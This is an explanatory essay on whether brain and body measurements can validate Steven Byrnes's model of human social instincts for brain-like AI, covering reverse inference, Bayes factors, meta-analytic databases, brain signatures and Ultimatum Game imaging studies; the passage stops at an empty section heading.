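# Brain and Body Responses to Unfairness, Others' Pain, Cooperation and Exclusion as Tests of a Model of Human Social Instincts

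## Why check a model of social instincts against the brain as well as behavior?

Human social instincts are innate reactions and reward signals that make other people's states and attitudes matter to a person. They give rise to compassion, spite, the wish for approval and the sense of fairness. Some AI safety researchers want to work out how the brain computes these signals, so that anyone who builds an artificial agent with brain-like learning algorithms could give it similar drives. The obvious way to test a model of these instincts is to build an agent based on it and see whether the agent acts as people do. Another test compares the agent's internal signals with those neuroscientists have recorded from people who received unfair offers, watched someone in pain, cooperated with a partner or were left out of a game. A validation target is any human measurement that a model or agent has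 to reproduce.

One reason to look inside an agent is that its behavior may not show why it acted. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Two artificial agents might each reject an offer of 2 out of 10. One has a built-in penalty for unequal splits that outweighs the 2 it would gain. The other values only money, but it learned to refuse low offers over many rounds of training, because its partners remembered its answers and offered less after it accepted a small amount.

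A single anonymous round, where a reputation has no use, can separate the two agents if the money-valuing agent calculates afresh each time. If refusing has become a habit, that agent will refuse in the anonymous round too. The difference may then show only after several hundred anonymous rounds, when the money-valuing agent has lost the habit because refusing keeps costing it money, while the other agent still has its built-in penalty. More behavioral tests would help, and some are cheap, but the tester has to think of the right ones in advance.

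Simple helping is also hard to interpret, as Sanyal (2026) points out in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*. An artificial agent may help because of an explicit social reward, a hard-coded bonus for helping, or direct access to the other agent's internal state. Sanyal therefore builds an agent whose workings a researcher can inspect. Researchers can't inspect a person that way, so brain and body measurements mostly help test whether people refuse low offers, or help, for the reason the designer wrote into the agent.

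### Byrnes's circuit

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a detailed model that could be tested this way. He describes it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026), a 2024 post last revised in May 2026. The model divides the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem (cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas) runs algorithms that start out more or less random and learn within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem (mainly hypothalamus and brainstem) holds circuits that the genome specifies. Its innate drives work like the reward function in reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which an agent learns from a score.

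This division raises the question of how learned concepts can trigger innate reactions. Suppose an acquaintance makes a political remark implying that the listener is stupid. The listener's understanding of the remark is a firing pattern in the cortex, built from concepts learned during the listener's lifetime. The genome cannot have wired that pattern to anything, yet the pattern has to set off an innate reaction. Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), calls this a symbol grounding problem, and the circuit is an attempt to solve it.

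In the model, crude innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and gait, much as other circuits respond to a skittering spider. They produce both false positives and false negatives. When one fires, it triggers what Byrnes now calls the social attention reflex. Before April 2026, he called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of one's own species.

The next components are short-term predictors, small supervised learners that Byrnes places mostly in the amygdala and neighboring structures. Each takes some of the brain's learned representations as input and learns to predict one innate signal, such as physiological arousal, by adjusting when its prediction differs from the actual signal. After some experience with spiders, hearing that one is behind the sofa is enough to make a person jumpy. The social attention reflex generalizes in the same way,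 so it can fire at the thought of an absent friend.

The model's social instincts depend on one type of predictor, which the May 2026 version calls the "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of the state of one's own body). It takes the cortex's representation of feelings as input and learns only while the person attends to their own bodily state. This lets it learn which of the cortex's unlabeled patterns go with real arousal or real pain.

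Now another person, Zoe, walks in. The social attention reflex pulls attention away from the observer's own body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the feeling-patterns in the cortex are no longer tied to the body, so they settle into whatever fits the rest of the scene, which is about Zoe. If Zoe looks stressed, the pattern for stress becomes active, and the predictor responds as it would to the observer's own stress. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes this output to the Steering Subsystem, which can use it as a signal that somebody else seems stressed. Learning is off at that moment, because otherwise the mismatch between Zoe's stress and the observer's calm body would gradually train the response away.

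Byrnes calls this event a transient empathetic simulation but concedes that even this phrase may overstate it, since the event could be only a learned association between a sight and a feeling. The simulation covers only feelings, so on this account no social instinct can respond directly to what another person sees or thinks.

Two more quantities turn the signal into a motive. One is a friend-or-enemy parameter, positive for people on one's own side and negative for people one hates. The other is the brief jump in arousal on noticing the person, which tracks how much seems to be at stake. A neighbor and a boss may both count as friends, but most people react more strongly to the boss's mood. Byrnes gives the circuit in words and diagrams. As a formula it comes to roughly

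reward = *g* × *a* × *f* × *p*

where *p* is the other person's apparent pleasure (negative for displeasure), *f* is the friend-or-enemy parameter, *a* is arousal, and *g* is 1 during the reflex and 0 otherwise. A friend's pain makes *f* positive and *p* negative, so the reward is negative, and the observer has a reason to relieve the pain. With an enemy both terms are negative and the reward is positive, which is schadenfreude. The plain product is a simplification: Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant all by itself.

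The same circuit is supposed to produce a wish for approval. It fires most when somebody makes eye contact or says hello, and that person is usually thinking about the observer at the time. The observer therefore learns to want other people to feel good *about the observer*. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) sorts the circuit's output into four streams. Sympathy and approval rewards concern friends, and schadenfreude and provocation rewards concern enemies. Approval and provocation rewards are the two that apply when the other person is thinking about the observer.

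Byrnes is more confident in some parts of the model than in others. Byrnes considers the innate detectors, the basic predictors and the two subsystems "rock-solid", and feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning and the reading-out of other people's feelings. Byrnes calls the compassion and spite circuit "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best", including its friend-or-enemy parameter, its arousal scaling and the resulting wish for approval.

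Everyday behavior does little to confirm the speculative part, because rival accounts predict much of the same behavior. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that feeling others' emotions as one's own follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward, rather than being a specially evolved ability. Byrnes, in *Against empathy-by-default*, replies that brains easily attach different feelings to similar situations; for example, a person can like feta and dislike tofu. Both views are consistent with a person wincing when a friend gets hurt.

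Fairness is less settled. *Challenges for safe and beneficial brain-like AGI*, an undated talk by Byrnes, names the sense of fairness and the desire for revenge as drives that did not yet have a good explanation. Notes from September 2026 in Byrnes's *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* report good progress on extending the framework to other social behaviors, including anger, but nothing written up. The published parts of the framework can still be combined to explain why someone rejects a low offer. The offer might lead the responder to see the proposer as an "enemy", so that the proposer's loss becomes rewarding. It might just as well be taken as a sign of contempt and hurt through the approval stream. A reader's comment under Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025), which Byrnes called good pushback, raised a similar question about why people punish norm violations. The commenter suggested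 that sympathy for a victim could start the practice when the violation does harm, and approval could keep it going, but that people also punish harmless offenses such as bad clothes, which may require a third motive.

### The evidence Byrnes wants

According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a solution should be readable pseudocode that fits observed behavior, including everyday experience. It should also make evolutionary sense and come with an account of how neurons carry it out. This standard already goes beyond behavior, but the neural evidence Byrnes has in mind is mostly not brain imaging.

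The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny cell groups, each with its own peculiar job, and Byrnes notes in *My AGI safety research* (2024) that researchers haven't yet measured most of them. To study the social attention reflex, Byrnes suggests finding an innate detector, such as the one for faces, tracing where its fibers go, and studying each destination. Byrnes also hopes for connectomes, complete maps of the connections between neurons. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes would "happily trade away 20 fMRI papers for one neural tracer paper". A tracer is a substance that reveals where a group of neurons sends its fibers.

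Cell-level work gives the broad picture some support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reviewed atlases of the whole mouse brain and found the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep structures, while the cortex and cerebellum repeat a small number of types many times. They interpret this as evidence of a steering and a learning subsystem, and cite rodent experiments in which stimulating specific cell groups produced thirst, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. This fits Byrnes's division well but does not test the compassion and spite circuit. Mesa (2026), in *From friend to foe*, reports a finding in mice that comes a little closer to testing it. A pathway from the hippocampus to the amygdala changes the feeling attached to a known individual, while the hippocampus's record of who that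 individual is stays stable. A brain that keeps identity and feeling separate could supply input to a friend-or-enemy parameter, though the mouse result concerns a learned feeling and does not locate the parameter.

Matching an agent to human imaging data is an addition to Byrnes's program, and the best argument for it is that the data come from people. Byrnes has "serious concerns" that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, which limits what studies of mice can settle. Byrnes hopes for a whole human connectome in the 2030s, but it would show only wiring, whereas imaging can record brain activity during a social event. Part of the proposed circuit may also be easy to scan, since Byrnes guesses that the interoceptive concept finder is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, or perhaps the insula, though he adds, "I really don't know".

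However, the circuit's innate core lies in small, deep structures that scanners image poorly. Scanners image the cortex well, but on Byrnes's theory the contents of the cortex are learned. A strong cortical response to unfairness could therefore reflect an instinct or years of being taught to share.

### What the instruments record

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active neurons draw in fresh blood, and the scanner detects the resulting change in blood oxygen, known as the BOLD signal. It measures this signal in small cubes of tissue called voxels, commonly two or three millimeters on a side, each holding hundreds of thousands of neurons. The signal peaks about five seconds after the event, so a transient empathetic simulation lasting a fraction of a second would blur into whatever happened just before and after it.

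The raw signal has no meaningful zero, so researchers report a contrast, which is the average signal in one condition minus the average in another, such as unfair offers minus fair ones. A region that "lights up" for unfair offers gave more signal for unfair offers than for fair ones, but it may have been active during both. The contrast reflects every difference between the conditions, and unfair offers are usually also smaller, more surprising and more often rejected.

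Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. It tracks brain activity to the millisecond but locates it only roughly, and researchers usually average many trials to get a clear waveform. Bodily measures such as heart rate, sweating and pupil size reflect arousal, so they could be used to check the arousal term *a*. Byrnes notes that the pupil follows arousal on a timescale of about a second and that skin conductance, which rises with sweating, is slower still. These measures don't distinguish positive from negative feelings, so researchers can't tell from a wide pupil whether the person is pleased or appalled.

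A few brain regions come up repeatedly. The anterior insula is cortex folded beneath the side of the brain, and it is active in many tasks, including those that involve pain, disgust, unfair offers and surprise. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe and is linked to pain, conflict and effort; some researchers call an overlapping area the mid-anterior cingulate. The ventral striatum, deep in the forebrain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the lower forehead, respond to rewards. The amygdala is inside the temporal lobe. All these regions belong to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem.

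Single imaging studies are often small, so researchers pool them. In a coordinate-based meta-analysis, they plot the locations of peak activity from many studies on a standard map of the brain and spread each point over a small surrounding region to allow for error. They then test where these regions overlap more than they would if the points were scattered at random. The result shows where the studies' findings coincide but not how large the effects were, and studies that found nothing contribute no points.

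### Three kinds of match

An agent could resemble these data in location, in trial-by-trial size, or in its response to an intervention.

A match in location is the easiest to claim. An artificial agent has no insula, so its designer has to choose a component to represent it and show that this component is active when the human insula is. Such a match rules out very little, because the insula responds to pain, disgust and surprise alike. Inferring a mental process from an active brain region is also generally risky.

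Trial-by-trial matching is a stricter test. The agent plays the same sequence of offers as the human participants, and the researcher checks whether its internal signal rises and falls with theirs. Even so, the two agents from the Ultimatum Game could both pass. Suppose the offers are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 out of 10. One agent's built-in penalty grows with each step away from an even split, and so does the other agent's learned estimate of what accepting will cost it in later rounds, so a human signal that tracks one will also track the other. To tell the agents apart, the experimenter needs trials on which the penalty and the estimate stop changing together, such as long runs of anonymous rounds, during which the learned estimate should fade but the built-in penalty should not.

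In an intervention, the researcher changes something and observes the effect. In people, the change might be a drug, magnetic stimulation through the skull or a new instruction; in the agent, it is an edit to the corresponding component. If the researcher deletes the first agent's unfairness penalty, it immediately accepts an offer of 2 out of 10. The second agent has no such penalty and keeps refusing until someone changes what it has learned about reputation. If a treatment reduced people's dislike of unequal splits without changing their concern for reputation, and they then accepted more low offers, the first agent would be the better model. Few treatments are that selective. A drug reaches many brain regions at once, and magnetic stimulation acts mainly on cortex near the skull, far from the hypothalamus.

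## How far can one reason from brain activity back to a mental process?

In most brain-imaging experiments, the experimenter sets up a situation, such as a low offer in the Ultimatum Game, and records which brain regions respond. Checking a model of social instincts against such data requires what neuroscientists call reverse inference, which means working out from the responses what the person's mind was doing. After a low offer, for example, one would have to determine whether the person disliked the unequal split, felt insulted, or hadn't expected so little.

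The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), complained of an "epidemic" of reasoning from brain activity back to mental processes. Typically, researchers find that area Z was active during a task, note that in earlier studies it was active when people were engaged in process X, and conclude that the people doing this task were engaged in process X. In one of Poldrack's examples, participants in an economic exchange could punish partners who had cheated them, and part of the striatum was active when they punished effectively. Because the striatum had also responded to rewards in other studies, the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding.

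As a deduction, the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes the grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have run a sprinkler. The conclusion would follow only if area Z were active when, and only when, process X was under way. Brain regions rarely meet this condition. Fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* notes.

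Poldrack still saw some value in reverse inference. Wet grass is some evidence of rain, and scientists often reason from effects back to likely causes. One can use probability to calculate how much evidence a particular activation provides.

### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The rule is

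odds after seeing the activity = odds before × Bayes factor

and the Bayes factor is

P(region active | process engaged) ÷ P(region active | process not engaged)

where P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a region is active in 60% of the studies that engage disgust and in 20% of those that don't. The Bayes factor is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. If the odds of disgust were 1 to 1 beforehand, seeing the region active raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

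Another region might be active in 80% of tasks that involve disgust and 70% of tasks that don't. The Bayes factor is then about 1.14, which raises a 50% probability of disgust to only 53%. This region responds to disgust more reliably than the previous one, but its activity is almost no evidence of disgust because the region would probably be active without it.

The conclusion also depends on how probable the mental process was before seeing the brain activity. Poldrack points out that researchers mostly use reverse inference when their task did not directly manipulate the process, and then this starting probability is fairly low. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that low offers trigger the spite circuit in Byrnes's model, seeing activity with a Bayes factor of 3 raises that to 25%.

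Combining evidence from two regions can strengthen the inference. Two Bayes factors of 3 multiply to 9, which raises even odds to a probability of 90%. But multiplying them is valid only if, once we know whether the process is present, activity in one region doesn't make activity in the other more likely. The anterior insula and the dACC tend to respond to the same tasks. If each were active exactly when the other was, the second region would add no information, and the probability would stay at the 75% that one region gives alone.

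Inferring a mental process from behavior has the same limits, as Poldrack also notes. People might refuse a low offer because they dislike unequal splits or because they care about their reputation, and the refusal itself barely helps to tell which. So a brain measurement is worth adding if it distinguishes the two motives better than the refusal does.

### Bayes factors from real studies

Poldrack calculated a Bayes factor from data in BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. The test case was Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language. Poldrack centered a cube 20 millimeters wide on a point in this area and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside the cube.

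| | Active in the cube | Not active in the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others. This gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, which would raise a 50% probability that a comparison involved language to 69%. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. So the evidence was weak even for one of the best-known pairings of a brain region with a mental function. Fewer than half of the 365 comparisons that reported activity in the cube involved language.

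Activity in a smaller region was stronger evidence of a mental process. A cube 4 millimeters wide had a Bayes factor of 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a cube 40 millimeters wide. In a standard atlas, the area that many researchers call Broca's has about the volume of a 28-millimeter cube, so a report of activity somewhere "in Broca's area" is weaker evidence than a report of activity at a precise point. The same is true of reports of activity somewhere "in the insula".

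The 8.5% is an average over whatever other tasks the database happens to include, so a different mix of tasks would give a different Bayes factor. BrainMap also sorted cognition under broad headings such as attention, memory and reasoning, so nobody could look up how often a region responds to contempt or to seeing someone else get more.

Five years later, Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*, automated the counting. Their software, Neurosynth, extracted 100,953 activation peaks from the tables of 3,489 articles. It labeled each article with the terms that made up more than one in a thousand of its words, so an article that used "pain" that often counted as a pain study. For each voxel, the software calculated how often pain studies reported activity within 10 millimeters, and how likely a study with activity there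 was to be a pain study. The second calculation, which is the reverse inference, gave every term a starting probability of 50% so that common terms would have no advantage.

The two calculations produced different maps. The dACC was consistently active in studies of pain, emotion and working memory (holding information in mind for a short time), so researchers in each field could easily have concluded that it had a key role in theirs. But the dACC and other areas involved in controlling attention and thought had some of the highest activation rates in the database. Some frontal regions that were consistently active in studies of emotion or pain were active even more often in other studies, so activity there made emotion or pain less likely. If a region were active in 20% of emotion studies and 25% of the others, for example, the Bayes factor would be 0.8, and activity there would lower a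 50% probability of emotion to 44%.

Other regions were more informative. For emotion, these were the amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. For pain, the strongest associations moved from the front of the insula toward the back when Yarkoni and colleagues switched from the forward calculation to the reverse one.

Some parts of the insula are active much more often than others. *Decoding the Role of the Insula in Human Cognition* (Chang, Yarkoni and colleagues, 2012) divided the insula into three parts, based on which other brain regions each part's activity rises and falls with, and then searched nearly 4,400 studies. It describes the upper front part as active in virtually all tasks that involve pursuing a goal. Studies report activity much less often in the lower front part, which earlier work had linked to taste, smell and social emotion, and in the back part, linked to pain and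 bodily sensation. A paper that reports "anterior insula" activity may therefore mean the upper front part, whose activity is nearly useless for reverse inference, or the lower front part, whose activity is more informative.

### Weaknesses of the databases

Neurosynth maps are easy to misread because they often show z-scores, which measure confidence that a word and a location are associated at all, rather than the strength of the association. With thousands of studies, a weak association can have a huge z-score. Suppose a region is active in 30% of 500 pain studies and 20% of 9,500 others. The z-score is above 5, and chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in ten million tries. Yet the Bayes factor is only 1.5, which raises a 50% probability that a study is about pain to 60%. Yarkoni made this objection in a dispute over whether dACC activity indicates pain, asking whether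 a z-score of 12.4 would put the probability of pain closer to 95% or to 25%, which cannot be determined from the z-score alone.

Even the probabilities in Neurosynth's reverse maps need converting for other base rates, because they are calculated as if half of all studies were about the term. A map value of 75% corresponds to a Bayes factor of 3. If the process is present in 5% of the cases of interest, the activity raises its probability to about 14%.

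Neurosynth's labels are a deeper problem, because the software assigns them by counting words, and authors use words for many reasons. An article about social exclusion whose authors believe that rejection hurts may well use "pain" more than once in a thousand words, which is enough for Neurosynth to count it as a pain study and include its activation peaks in the brain map for pain. Anyone who uses that map to show that exclusion is painful is partly using those authors' theory as evidence for itself. Yarkoni and colleagues acknowledged that word counts do not easily separate physical from emotional pain. The software also pooled every comparison in an article and did not distinguish increases from decreases in activity, although Yarkoni and colleagues found that decreases were few and had little effect on the results.

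Later projects have tried to improve on this. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* uses whole brain images that researchers have shared online, which contain far more information than a table of peaks. Someone still has to decide which mental processes each image involved, and psychologists tend to invent new terms as they go along. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) therefore proposed building formal vocabularies of mental processes, like those biologists use for genes.

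Others hope to avoid the familiar labels for mental processes. Genon and colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers start from a brain region, gather every task associated with it, and look for the one basic computation behind them all. De Brigard and Gessell argue in *The mirage of big-data phrenology* that this approach has serious difficulties of its own. Its success would also create a problem for anyone modeling social instincts. If the insula's basic computation turned out to be flagging important events of any kind, an agent with a component that matched the insula would detect such events but wouldn't necessarily have a sense of fairness.

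In the most careful recent study of the insula, *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes*, Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026) pooled individual brain images from 540 people and grouped them by the tasks people did rather than by word labels. The tasks fell into four categories: physical pain, pleasant or desirable things, unpleasant things other than physical pain, and cognitive control, which includes working memory. Each category had three kinds of task, with three studies of each kind and 15 people per study. Because pain raised activity across most of the insula, Kwon and colleagues adjusted for each person's overall level of insula activity before looking for local differences.

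| Response | Voxels, out of 6,012 in the insula |
|---|---|
| All four categories | 120 |
| Pain only | 320 |
| Cognitive control only | 142 |
| Unpleasant things only | 75 |
| Pleasant things only | 14 |

Fewer than one in ten voxels met the standard for responding to only one category. The 120 all-purpose voxels were in the upper front part of the insula, where Chang and colleagues had found the least selectivity. In data from 608 other people, each group of selective voxels again responded more to its own category than to the others, though a task with money rewards also activated the voxels selective for cognitive control.

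Kwon and colleagues also trained a computer program to identify the category from the pattern of insula activity, and tested it on studies not used in training. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time for pain, 61% for pleasant things, 52% for cognitive control and 33% for unpleasant things. The last result was not reliably better than chance. An unfair offer is unpleasant but causes no physical pain, so it would presumably belong to the unpleasant category, which the program identified least accurately.

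Kwon and colleagues also use Bayes factors, but unlike Poldrack, they reason from mind to brain. They compare the hypothesis that a voxel responds to pain with the hypothesis that it doesn't. *Extracting Weight of Evidence from p-Value via Bayesian Approach* applies Bayes factors to meta-analyses of activation peaks. The Bayes factor can be large for "this region responds to unfair offers" and small for "activity in this region means that someone feels unfairly treated".

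### Narrower questions

Much of the difficulty comes from interpreting a region's activity across everything a person might be doing. Researchers know which task their participants are doing, so Florian Hutzler proposed calculating the probabilities within that task alone. For example, the insula's response to a painful jab doesn't matter in an experiment where no one receives one.

Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis but replied that it justifies few actual reverse inferences, because researchers almost always make them about tasks where they don't know what to expect. The analysis may apply better to the Ultimatum Game, since researchers keep using the same simple game. Even so, calculating a Bayes factor within the game requires some trials on which the process was present, some on which it was absent, and a way to tell them apart without the brain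 data. An experimenter could have a computer generate some of the offers at random, but the inference would then be only as reliable as the assumption that nobody feels insulted by a random offer.

Another proposal, from the philosopher Edouard Machery, compares only the hypotheses that are in competition. The denominator of the Bayes factor becomes how often the region is active when a specific rival process is at work, rather than how often it is active whenever the process of interest is absent. A region that responds to many processes can still distinguish between two hypotheses if it responds to the process proposed by one and not the other. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* lists Machery's work among the responses to the problem. *There and Up Again* (2013) similarly argues that imaging seldom confirms a psychological hypothesis by itself but can help researchers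 choose between competing ones.

Brain activity can help distinguish between the two agents from the Ultimatum Game, one with a built-in penalty for unequal splits and the other with a learned concern for its reputation. Suppose a region is active in 60% of people who dislike unequal splits and 20% of people who are guarding their reputation. Activity there is then three times as likely with dislike as with concern for reputation. But suppose surprise at a low offer would also activate the region 80% of the time. If all three explanations started out equally likely, seeing the activity makes the probability 50% for surprise, 37.5% for dislike of unequal splits, and 12.5% for concern for reputation. Dislike is still three times as likely as concern for reputation, but it is probably not the explanation.

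In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani explain that philosophers call this problem the "best of a bad lot". They distinguish a weak form of reverse inference, which suggests hypotheses worth testing, from a strong form, which gives grounds for accepting one. Poor selectivity does little harm to the weak form. If an unexpected response in the striatum prompts someone to test whether people will pay to punish, the test can provide the evidence. Validating an agent requires the strong form, because the human process is supposed to be the standard the agent has to meet.

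A long-running debate about moral judgment shows how hard that is. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people considering moral dilemmas, some of them "personal", such as pushing one person off a bridge to save several others. They inferred from differences in activity in several brain regions that the personal dilemmas engaged emotion more. They also found that people took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than inappropriate, while impersonal dilemmas showed the opposite pattern. In 2006, Poldrack cited this as a good example of behavioral evidence strengthening a reverse inference. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a recent critique, is more critical of the imaging evidence. It takes up an argument that if the regions aren't specific to emotion or to reasoning, their activity hardly tests a theory that depends on separating the two.

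### Brain signatures

In the examples so far, a region counts as either active or not. A brain signature instead uses the whole pattern of activity. Researchers have built signatures for pain people feel and for pain they see in others, and in principle the method works for any experience an experimenter can produce on demand.

Training starts with scans from many people in known conditions, such as painful and harmless heat. Each scan becomes a long list of numbers, one for each voxel; Weiskopf gives 10,000 to 50,000 as a typical length. An algorithm then gives every voxel a weight, positive or negative, choosing the weights that best separate the two conditions or best predict the participants' ratings. To apply the signature to a new scan, the researcher multiplies each voxel's activity by its weight and adds up the results:

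score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x is a voxel's activity, w is its weight, and b is a constant. If three voxels have weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and activities of 2, 1 and 3, and b is zero, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1. If the cutoff is 0.8, the signature classifies the scan as pain.

The researcher must fix the weights before testing them on new people. When there are many more voxels than scans, an algorithm can nearly always find weights that sort the training scans perfectly, and those weights may rely on chance features of those scans. Sorting the training scans correctly is therefore very weak evidence that the weights will work on other people.

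A useful signature must respond when the process is present (sensitivity), stay below the cutoff when it is absent (specificity), and generalize to new people, scanners and tasks. Yarkoni and colleagues trained a classifier on published peaks and applied it to 281 individual brain maps from people who had done a working memory task, looked at unpleasant pictures or received painful heat. Their results give an idea of realistic sensitivity and false-alarm rates. The last column below gives the Bayes factor for a positive result, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate.

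| Process | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 94% | 80% | 4.7 |
| Emotion | 70% | 86% | 5 |
| Pain | 65% | 98% | about 33 |

All three Bayes factors are higher than Poldrack's 2.3 for Broca's area, and the one for pain is strong evidence by the usual convention. But the 281 maps covered only pain, working memory and unpleasant pictures, so the result helps distinguish pain from the other two, but not from itching, nausea or a loud bang.

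High scores can also mislead when the process is rare. Suppose a signature for spite has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and spite occurs on 5% of trials. In 1,000 trials, the signature will detect 45 of the 50 spiteful ones and give false alarms on 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 positive results, or 32%, will be correct. If spite occurred on half of all trials, 90% of the positive results would be correct. An experimenter who tests the signature on equal numbers of spiteful and neutral trials may therefore overestimate how reliable a positive result would be in ordinary life, if spite is rarer there.

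Testing a signature against too narrow a range of conditions can also make it seem more specific than it is. Suppose researchers train and test a signature for unfairness on unfair and fair offers, again with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The Bayes factor is 9. If 60% of people who have just lost a fair lottery also score above the cutoff, the Bayes factor for unfairness over plain disappointment is only 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. Scanning more people with the original offers would not have revealed this problem, because specificity depends on which alternatives the researchers tested.

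Generalization is often the weakest point. In the data from Yarkoni and colleagues, the classifier recognized pain in 80% of participants in one study but 47% in the other two, probably because the first study had many more trials per person. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* notes that classifiers for a narrow set of tasks can be very accurate, but that there was little evidence their learned patterns carry over to new laboratories, designs and populations. Researchers therefore improve a signature over many rounds. Kragel (2018) describes them building a measure of a mental construct, testing it, and sometimes redefining the construct when the results don't fit.

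Even an excellent signature of a mental process may not show where or how the brain carries it out. Weiskopf distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which needs only a reliable sign that the process is occurring, from functional reverse inference, which also requires that the activity carry out the process. Doctors make a predictive inference when they use the level of hemoglobin A1C in the blood as a sign of diabetes. Similarly, a signature of lying could be accurate enough for a court even if it detected only a side effect of the intention to deceive.

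The weights can mislead here because a voxel can improve the score without responding to pain. In the three-voxel example, the voxel with the weight of −0.2 might only pick up the person's heartbeat, which also disturbs the first voxel. Subtracting it would then reduce the heartbeat's effect on the score. A designer who built an agent with a component for every heavily weighted voxel could end up including one that models the heartbeat.

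### Two steps from a scan to an agent

Validating an agent takes two inferences, one from human brain activity to a process in the person, and one from that process to a variable in the agent. The Bayes factors above concern only the first. Suppose the scans and the starting odds together make it 75% likely that people refuse low offers because they dislike unequal splits. The agent contains a number that grows as the split becomes more unequal. Whether this number amounts to the same dislike depends on what it does in the agent, such as whether it makes accepting less attractive and whether it persists when reputation cannot matter. More human scans can't show this, so researchers have to examine the agent. If they become 75% confident that the number amounts to the same dislike, assuming the first conclusion is right, the probability that the agent and the people refuse for the same reason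 is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%.

Comparing the agent's number directly with the insula signal would leave out the human mental process. If both measured only surprise, they would still match, even though neither measured fairness.

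## What happens in the brain when people receive unfair offers?

The idea that the anterior insula responds to unfairness comes largely from one small experiment. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned 19 people as responders. Before the scan, each responder met ten partners and was told they would play one $10 round with each. No partner would learn how the responder had answered the others, so refusing one offer couldn't improve the next. In another ten rounds the offers came from a computer, and in ten more the responder received money for pressing a button.

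The experimenters had fixed the "human" offers in advance. Five were even splits, one gave the responder $3, two gave $2 and two gave $1. The computer made the same ten offers. Responders accepted every even split and nearly all the $3 offers. When the offer came from a person, they refused about half of the $2 offers and about 60% of the $1 offers. They refused the same offers significantly less often when the computer made them.

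Unfair offers from people produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula on both sides of the brain, the anterior cingulate, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC). The DLPFC is an area on the outer side of the frontal lobe that helps people keep a goal in mind. The insula responded more to offers of $1 than to offers of $2. It also responded more to an unfair offer from a person than to the same offer from the computer or to a low payment in the button-pressing rounds, so the amount of money alone can't explain its activity.

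Sanfey and colleagues concluded that the insula response reflected a negative emotion, because earlier studies had found anterior insula activity during pain, hunger, thirst, anger and disgust. This is a reverse inference from a region that responds to many things, but they tried to support it with behavioral data. Responders with a stronger right insula response refused more unfair offers (a correlation of 0.45), and the right insula was more active on trials where the responder went on to refuse. DLPFC activity alone did not predict refusals. The insula was more active than the DLPFC on refused offers and less active on accepted ones. Sanfey and colleagues therefore suggested that the insula represents the emotional goal of resisting unfairness, the DLPFC the goal of earning money, and the cingulate the conflict between the two.

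The link with decisions was statistically weak. With 19 people, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.75. The comparison of refused and accepted trials used only the $1 and $2 offers from humans, four per person. Chance would produce a difference that large in the predicted direction about 3% of the time, or about 6% if differences in either direction count. Even a strong link wouldn't show that the brain signal reflected emotion, since a signal tracking how far an offer fell below the responder's expectations could predict refusals just as well.

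After the Ultimatum Game, the responders played a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the same partners. In that game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. Responders who expected to meet a partner again had a reason to look tough, so they might have refused unfair offers to protect their reputation rather than because they disliked unfairness. Sanfey and colleagues replied that they had also run the Ultimatum Game with no second game after it, and the refusal rates differed by only a percentage point or two.

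### Receiving an offer and deciding to refuse it

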